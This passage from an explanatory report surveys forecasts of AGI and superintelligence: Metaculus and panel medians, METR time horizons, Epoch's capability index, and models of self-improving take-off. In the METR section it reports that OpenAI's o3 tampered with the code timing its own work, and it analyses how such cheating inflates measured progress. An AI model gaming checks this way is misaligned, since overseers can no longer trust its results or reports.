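These changes of two or three years matter to someone planning for 2030 but hardly affect the chance of AGI by 2070. The forecasts may change further. On 5 November 2026, ten days after those in the table, the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several prominent figures in AI safety then warned of superintelligence within a few years or even sooner.

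### Why the medians do not add up

Adding the median gap of 28 months to the weak-AGI date of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before Metaculus users expect the first general AI. Superintelligence could in principle come first, because it might lack the robotic skills that general AI requires, but probably few forecasters have that in mind.

Part of the problem is that medians do not generally add. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, and the gap after it is also equally likely to last one, two or nine years, however long weak AGI took. Each median is two years, so adding them gives four. But there are nine equally likely totals:

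| | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI in 1 year | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Weak AGI in 2 years | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Weak AGI in 9 years | 10 | 11 | 18 |

In order, they are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18, so the median is 10. Superintelligence comes early only if both stages are short, because one long stage is enough to delay it for years.

The Metaculus forecasts are lopsided in the same way, with the median much closer to the early end of the range than to the late end. If we fit long-tailed curves to both sets of quartiles and assume that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, the median date for superintelligence is roughly the start of 2032. That is about two years later than the simple sum and after the date for general AI, so the contradiction disappears.

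However, the length of the gap may depend on when weak AGI arrives, as it does in the AI Futures Project's model. If an earlier weak AGI always meant a shorter gap, the medians would add exactly and the date would again be January 2030. A partial link would give a date between the two.

The definitions and the people also differ from question to question. About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weak AGI, but only 357 have forecast the gap, so at least four in five of the first group have not. The 357 may have a special interest in superintelligence, and may also expect it sooner than other users do. Nothing on the platform makes the answers to separate questions consistent.

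Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), which asks about a "superintelligent oracle", shows a similar inconsistency. An oracle only answers questions, so it should take no longer to build than a superintelligent AI that could also serve as one. The oracle's median was indeed shorter in late 2025, at about 21 months. But in October 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the oracle would take more than 159 months, while the equivalent figure for a superintelligent AI was 120 months in July 2025 and 117 in October 2026. This is most likely because different people answered the two questions.

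The chance of superintelligence by the end of 2070 depends more on the long delays some forecasters expect than on the median delay. In July 2025, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence would last more than 600 months, or 50 years. If weak AGI arrives in September 2027, about 520 months would remain until the end of 2070. Combining the 12% with the more recent quartiles gives a roughly 85% chance of superintelligence by then, or slightly less after allowing for the possibility that weak AGI arrives much later. This is far above the 53% that the expert panel's dates imply with a ten-year take-off.

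Several things could explain such a large difference. Metaculus users start counting from an easier milestone and answered five months later. They also chose to take part, whereas FRI selected its experts. The panel's 20% chance of no AGI this century also limits its 2070 forecast, even if take-off is instant.

### Economists, AI specialists and superforecasters

A survey of several professions should show whether people disagree about AI mainly because of their professions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It described three levels of AI capability that might exist by 2030.

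In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. The rapid scenario comes close to superintelligence, though surpassing humans at most tasks is a lower bar than surpassing them at virtually all tasks.

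The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined. All five groups expected substantial advances by 2030, and the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each. Murphy and colleagues had similarly found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists rarely differed by a statistically significant amount, so someone's profession does little to predict when they expect AGI.

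Karger and colleagues also asked economists how the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030, would affect the American economy. The economists expected growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. The researchers found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, rather than how quickly AI would improve. An economist who predicts ordinary growth in 2050 may therefore still expect very capable AI by then.

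In the first three panel surveys, conducted in 2025, AI specialists tended to expect slightly more progress than superforecasters did. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened before, and most announcements of revolutionary technology have led to little. AI specialists know more about what current systems can do, though they are a self-selected group.

By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters had largely caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's impact by 2040 and compared their answers with those they had given nine months earlier. The superforecasters had raised their average forecast by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and the experts had raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', a small gap compared with the 26 years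 between the experts' lower and upper quartiles, 2039 and 2065.

It is unclear which group deserves more trust on a question about 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. Superforecasters have also demonstrated their skill only over short periods. A 2015 study, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, whereas 2070 is about 16,000 days away.

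### Smaller groups and betting markets

Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) dates this forecast to January 2026, but the numbers match one the team published around 2023, so they are probably out of date. A smooth curve through the earlier forecast gives roughly 70% by 2070. The forecast defined AGI as a system that could pass a difficult Turing test. This may be a poor measure of how powerful an AI is, because judges might still recognise it by some harmless quirk long after it had transformed the economy.

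Prediction markets let people bet on an event, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In January 2026, according to TechBullion, prices on Kalshi implied a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, while prices on Polymarket implied a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The two numbers are hard to compare because the Kalshi bet is about a single company and the Polymarket bet has an earlier deadline.

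The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where people bet with play money, uses the same criteria as the Metaculus question and has given an expected year of 2036. That year is an average, which even a small chance of arrival near the end of the century makes later. A market with a median in the early 2030s could easily have an average of 2036.

None of these bets extends to superintelligence in 2070. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest. They have also been slow to offer conditional bets, such as one on how soon superintelligence will follow AGI, partly because the markets would have to refund everyone if the condition were never met.

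### Who benefits from being right about 2070?

Metaculus has scheduled the superintelligence question to resolve in 2200 and the oracle question in 2300, unless events settle them sooner, so users may never be penalized for a careless forecast or credited for a careful one. Forecasters have much more to gain on short-term questions, such as those in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, where the human participants recently shared a $5,000 prize.

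Betting real money does not solve the problem. Suppose a market sold a contract that paid $1 at the end of 2070 if superintelligence existed by then. At 4% interest, 18 cents in a savings account today would also grow to about $1 by 2070, so even someone certain of superintelligence should pay no more than 18 cents for the contract. Readers might take that price for an 18% chance, even though every trader was certain. The market could correct this by paying interest on traders' stakes.

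Paying interest on bets would not help if superintelligence changed what money is worth. Someone who expects it to kill everyone has no reason to bet on it, because nobody could collect. Someone who expects it to make everyone rich has little reason to, because the winnings would matter less. Both would rather have the money before superintelligence arrives, so the price could be too low even if traders thought superintelligence very likely.

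The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists incentives for truthful long-run forecasts among the problems the institute works on. One approach is to score people on how well they predict what other forecasters will think. They get a score within months or years and have good reason to study the arguments, but they are also rewarded for staying close to the majority. A panelist who is sure that AGI is coming in 2032, and equally sure that most colleagues will keep saying 2050, would score best by predicting that the panel will say 2050.

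## How are measured trends in AI turned into dates?

Surveys, panels and prediction platforms collect opinions. Another way to get a date is to measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend. The forecaster chooses a measure, works out how quickly it has been growing, chooses a threshold that stands for the milestone, and calculates when the trend will cross it. For a measure that doubles at a steady rate:

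date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left. If the measure is at 1 and the threshold is 64, six doublings remain, which take six years at one doubling a year.

Data can settle the starting value and, less firmly, the doubling time. The threshold is a judgement, because nobody has ever measured a superintelligence.

### Biological anchors

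In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this method to computing power. Her draft report on "biological anchors" forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI systems of 2020 were too weak for their test results to be much use in predicting this, so she based her threshold on biology.

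Cotra took several estimates of the computation needed to train a mind and estimated when someone could afford each amount, given that computing was getting cheaper, algorithms were becoming more efficient and budgets were growing. One estimate is the number of operations a human brain performs on the way to skilled adulthood. The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁴ over the first 32 years of life, or about a billion (10⁹) seconds. A much higher estimate, about 10⁴¹, counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much computation current methods would need to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as the brain.

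Suppose the largest AI project can buy a millionth of the computation it needs, and the amount it can buy doubles every year. A million is about 2²⁰, so the project has to wait 20 years. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, it has to wait another ten. The highest of Cotra's biological figures is about 56 doublings above the lowest, so at this rate the choice of anchor alone could move the date by 56 years.

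In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had lowered the threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research might be enough, since it could help build the remaining capabilities, and that such a system might need less training. OpenAI probably used more than the lowest anchor of 10²⁴ operations to train GPT-4, but GPT-4 did not cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is evidence against treating that anchor as a literal threshold.

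### How METR measures a time horizon

A measure from METR, a Berkeley research group, has largely replaced comparisons with the human brain in trend forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly software engineering, with some reasoning problems.

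Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, divides the calculation into three steps. METR times skilled people on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. Finally, it reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is a logistic one, which can take this form:

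p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of *k*. With a horizon of 16 hours and *k* equal to 1, the curve gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
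| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 50 minutes | 95% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

A time horizon therefore doesn't measure how long a model works, and a model can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. The figures in the table are close to METR's for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, which had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours.

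Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. An employer who had to check and often redo half of an assistant's work might save little time. The fitted curve gives a value for 99%, but that value depends heavily on the curve having the right shape. Measuring it directly would take a great many attempts, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. The 80% horizon is a compromise, but it is not a separate test of reliability, because METR takes it from the same fitted curve as the 50% figure, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains.

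Models also achieve some of their apparent successes by cheating. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had tampered with the code that timed it. Counting such attempts as successes would make the horizon too long. Counting them as failures could make it too short, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Suppose a model appears to complete half of its 16-hour tasks, but cheated on a fifth of the ones it completed. Its success rate without cheating is 40%, and if the curve keeps its shape, the horizon falls from 16 hours to about 11. At recent rates of progress, the horizon would grow from 11 hours back to 16 in about two months. Cheating would distort a forecast more if it became more common with each new model, because it would then account for some of the horizon's apparent growth.

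### The latest horizons

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. The table adds the two most important results since then.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
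| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The recent values are much less certain than the older ones. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that set.

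METR has since added much longer tasks and published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The Information reported from these results that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats that account, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

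In 2025, METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included in the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 210 days for the long-run trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025.

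Growth plausibly sped up because AI companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The blog post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The figure of 3.6 months from November suggests that the slowdown had not begun, though a few noisy results could hide one.

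### From 16 hours to a year of work

Suppose the milestone is software work that takes one person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours. To reach it from 16 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which is just under seven doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for this starting point and for a second one, which treats GPT-6 Astra's working week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting from 16 hours in April 2026 | Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
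|---|---|---|
| 89 days | late 2027 | early 2028 |
| 3.6 months | spring 2028 | spring 2028 |
| 4 months | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | spring 2030 | late 2029 |

The starting point hardly matters here, but changing the doubling time moves the date by more than two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exactly known, although some come from very few people, and METR had to estimate others because nobody completed the task. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

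With a doubling time of four months, an error of that size moves the date for year-long tasks by only five months. A possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for could matter more. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the group of people METR timed is too small and too unrepresentative to support the chart at all, and that the tasks are too unlike real work. METR has acknowledged the second problem. It scores the tasks automatically, the model rarely has to deal with other people or AI agents, and few tasks punish a mistake severely. If success on such tasks is a poor guide to success on ordinary software projects, "a year of work" in the example means a year of work on unusually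 tidy tasks.

The example also assumes that the trend will continue through seven doublings, although each doubling has needed more computing power and electricity. That is a reasonable assumption over two years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also build on time horizons. Extending the same trend for twenty years assumes far more than the data can show.

### One score for many tests

A time horizon covers little beyond software. The research organisation Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' capability together, so it can compare models that took different tests and continue the index after an old test becomes too easy. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

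The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Scores on OpenAI's version have risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR relied partly on Anthropic's version, AECI, to estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

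Forecasters can convert ECI points into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own results. This agreement is reassuring but not surprising, since both measures draw on many of the same models and include a lot of programming.

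No one knows what ECI score would correspond to superintelligence. Suppose one forecaster thinks it is 30 points above today's best model and another thinks it is 300 points above. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the first would expect superintelligence in about two years and the second in about 21. Both accept all existing measurements, and no test available today could show which of them is right.

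The scale may not support either calculation. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a true interval scale, one on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Scores can put models in order without showing how far apart they are. If models from three successive years score 10, 20 and 30, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the same order but makes progress appear to speed up. Time horizons are better because an hour is a real unit, but going from one hour to two may not be the same step in ability as going from 1,000 hours to 2,000.

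### Naam's objection

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay by the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, compares these trends with what happens when AI company staff give their real work to AI. Naam published it on the day METR released its November results. He argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both the length of the tasks AI can handle and how quickly that length is growing.

According to Naam, whose evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, models complete 80% of real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The task horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's, at roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long as Google's, at roughly six hours. By the same comparison, the horizons in the original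 *AI 2027* scenario were more than a hundred times too long.

Naam attributes the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work to the way researchers build benchmarks. A test that a computer can mark needs a clear goal and a checkable answer, so benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. He also thinks the gap is widening. He writes that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, a few more doublings will not close the gap, because performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks.

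Naam's analysis includes almost nothing on Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable data. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report on progress at the company.

### What the OpenAI data show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), shows that the agents are still far from reliable. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

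Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% of the time when they wrote software for running finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences, so it could change just because staff started using agents for different work.

Both success rates had risen sharply since March, which seems to conflict with Naam's claim of slow growth. Fitting METR's type of curve to the published figures suggests an explanation. The calculation assumes that all tasks in a group have the same length, near the middle of the group's range (2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other).

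| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The length of real tasks that agents could complete with 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the length they could complete with 80% success barely grew. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The October figure also matches Naam's 16 minutes, although he used a different method.

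Extending these lines to a working year of 2,000 hours gives very different dates, late 2030 for the 50% horizon and about 2047 for the 80% horizon. Two percentages are a weak basis for a curve, particularly at 80%, which lies well outside the range they cover. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and the date would have been about the start of 2033. The 2047 date deserves little trust because a difference of three percentage points can move it by 14 years. Naam had results for more task lengths, so his estimate of the current horizon is firmer, but his growth rate still rests on only a few months.

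### How much of the gap remains?

Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimated task lengths for their own experienced staff, the same work would count as a much shorter task. Naam accepts this but points out that his gaps are several times larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves a factor of about three or four, which is only seven or eight months of progress if task lengths double every four months. But ten is the top of the range, and a smaller correction would leave a larger gap.

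OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks its staff gave agents may also have changed as the models improved. People tend to give harder jobs to a more capable assistant, so its success rate can stay the same while its ability rises. That would make growth look slower than it was. But staff may also have learned to avoid requests that agents handle badly, which would make growth look faster.

Naam's objection is therefore strong as a warning about present systems, since a horizon of 40 hours does not mean that a company can leave an AI alone for a week. It is weaker as a forecast, because even a 41-fold gap, if it stays constant, would delay AI's ability to do year-long tasks by less than two years if the horizon doubles every four months. Only slower growth on real work would cause a delay of decades, and the evidence for slower growth covers a few months at one company.

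### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November report supports Naam in a different way, because it includes work that a computer cannot easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

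Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this weakness. It works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as it often can in programming and mathematics. It is less suited to choosing research directions, because it may take years to learn whether a choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the faster pace might not extend to work that is harder to check.

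OpenAI's researchers reported a similar pattern. They said people came up with most of the main ideas behind the company's recent models, and they thought people were still better than AI at choosing what to study. One researcher was far from sure that this advantage would last.

These results do not justify a late date. A growth rate can't be calculated from a single score of zero useful designs, and models could go from useless to helpful within a year, as they did with programming. Researchers will need several years of repeated results from the judgement tests before they can fit a trend.

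### Beyond the best human experts

Forecasters can try to apply time horizons to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe an ASI as more capable than a large organisation of people, so the threshold might be a task that would take 1,000 people ten years, or 20 million hours of work. Getting there from a time horizon of one working year would take about 13 doublings. If the trends in the worked example continued, time horizons would reach this threshold between 2031 and 2038.

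The arithmetic for turning a trend into a date is easy, but hours of human work are probably the wrong unit. Some tasks depend on an insight that most people would never have, however long they worked. A thousand competent physicists working for ten years might not have found general relativity, and adding another thousand would not necessarily have helped. METR's method measures a task by how long it takes humans, so it cannot assign a length to a problem that no human can solve. Solving such problems would most clearly distinguish a superintelligence from a fast, tireless human-level worker.

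Extrapolation works best for the question it was designed to answer, which is when AI will be able to complete tasks of a given length. If growth continues at close to the rates of the past seven years, AI will complete year-long software tasks about half the time by around 2030, or a year or two later if performance on real work lags behind test performance by as much as Naam says. Today's young workers would then have some 40 years left before retirement. Even at the slowest rate in the table, one doubling every seven months, there is time for task length to double about 75 times by the end of 2070, so a demanding threshold for superintelligence cannot by itself push the date past then. A later date would require growth to slow dramatically, or superintelligence to depend on something that more hours of human-level work cannot supply. The charts contain very little evidence about either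 possibility.

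## How long would it take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence?

Published estimates for this step, known as the take-off, range from days to decades. Its length depends largely on how fast progress becomes once AI systems do the research. Past trends in AI performance cannot narrow the range much, because people did most of the research behind those trends.

### From Good to Christiano

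Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But the second improvement might be so much harder than the first that the better machine takes longer to find it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), arguing that an explosion may not follow if good ideas become scarce quickly enough or if research needs something that AI cannot supply.

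In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided take-offs into fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades or centuries. He treated the speed as the skilled effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Because the effort rises steeply once the system can improve itself, he thought a slow take-off less likely than the other two, although a steep rise in resistance could still cause one.

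The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about take-off in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that fairly small changes to an ape's brain had led to science and cities, so a modest change to an AI's design might also bring an enormous gain, and the AI could then redesign itself again. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, quote his later view that the intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds".

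Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a huge stock of specialised knowledge, which many people and firms have built up and share through trade. He thought a single project could not quickly replace all of it. But he also thought the world economy might double within weeks or months once machines could replace most workers. The two disagreed more about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else than about whether the change would be fast.

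In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual take-off. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and companies will already be using it as much as they can. He proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any in modern times.

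Here are two invented futures, with world output in 2035 set to 100:

| End of year | Slow take-off | Fast take-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 100 | 100 |
| 2036 | 112 | 103 |
| 2037 | 130 | 106 |
| 2038 | 157 | 109 |
| 2039 | 200 | 113 |
| 2040 | 400 | 226 |

In the slow version, the world economy quadruples in five years. Bostrom would call that a moderate take-off, so people who expect a "slow" take-off may mean anything from a few years to a century. To judge whether superintelligence will come before today's young workers retire, it is safer to ask forecasters for a number of years.

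Christiano's test also measures economic output instead of intelligence. If a company kept its best systems for its own research, or governments restricted their use, superintelligence could arrive after eight years of steady improvement without the economy having doubled in any four-year period. The test would then be misleading about how much warning people had.

The scenario *AI 2027* describes one of the faster take-offs that forecasters have worked out in detail. In it, superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is automated, as its co-author recounts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

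### A model of self-improvement

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces technology, and several groups have applied it to AI software. It can take this form:

dS/dt = c·R^λ·S^(1−β)

S is the level of AI software, and dS/dt is how fast it is improving. R is the amount of research, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate or obstruct each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

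The most important number is r = λ/β, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI then takes over all the research while computing power stays fixed. Software that is twice as good lets a company run the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. Substituting S for R and dividing by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the one before.

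With β equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes six months, the doublings take this long:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 7.4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Third | 9.1 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 11.2 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 13.8 | 6 | 2.0 |
| All five | about 47 months | 30 months | about 19 months |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at 0.7, the tenth doubling takes more than three years. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. At 1.4, the times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would take only about 25 months, at which point the equation gives infinitely good software.

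Software can't become infinitely good, so r must eventually fall below 1. For example, no program running on a pocket calculator could match a top scientist. The useful question is how far software can improve before it nears its limits.

In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations to train, whereas a brain performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. They think software could improve well beyond that, because a brain gets little data for its size, spends much of its time on things unrelated to its work, and has biological constraints that a computer does not.

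Altogether, Davidson and Houlden put the limit six to sixteen powers of ten above the first such AI. The computing power used to develop AI, adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. They admit the upper part of the range involves a lot of guesswork. The largest documented gain they mention is a hundredfold improvement in three years.

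### Estimates of r

Progress can speed up even if ideas get harder to find (β above zero), as long as the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it (r above 1). Data are needed to tell whether it does. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is still a common reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, and it appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the evidence for such an explosion is too weak.

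Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's data on image-recognition software, which they consider the best available. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They then make five adjustments to get from image recognition to a future in which AI does all the research:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch AI's data on image recognition | 1.4 |
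| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training gives more capable models as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The data leave out improvements made after the main training run | about 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | about 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new methods for | about 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers will have used up some of the easier ideas by 2030 | about 1.2 |

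The result is above 1, but not by much. If better training made models cheaper without making them more capable, the doubling in the second row would disappear and r would fall to about 0.6. That doubling depends on a judgement about how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a multiplier of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for such uncertainty by giving r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and their probability distribution over that range gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1.

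Cunningham and his co-authors, mostly academic economists, use a simpler method. If research and software have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, with both rates on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that each has roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The input estimate includes both researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Other estimates of efficiency that they list would give very different answers:

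| Growth in efficiency | What it covers | r, if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | Main training run, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times a year | Main training run, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times a year | Main training run, the estimate they use | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times a year | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times a year | All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

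Every value in the last column comes from a published measurement, but the outcomes they imply range from a rapid fizzle to a strong explosion. The two methods also measure software in slightly different units, so the 1.0 here and the 1.2 from Forethought agree less closely than they seem to.

### How strong is the feedback now?

An r of 1 is enough to keep progress going only if better software brings a matching increase in research. Today's AI does only part of the research, so the increase may be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to calculate how large the increase would have to be to keep progress going.

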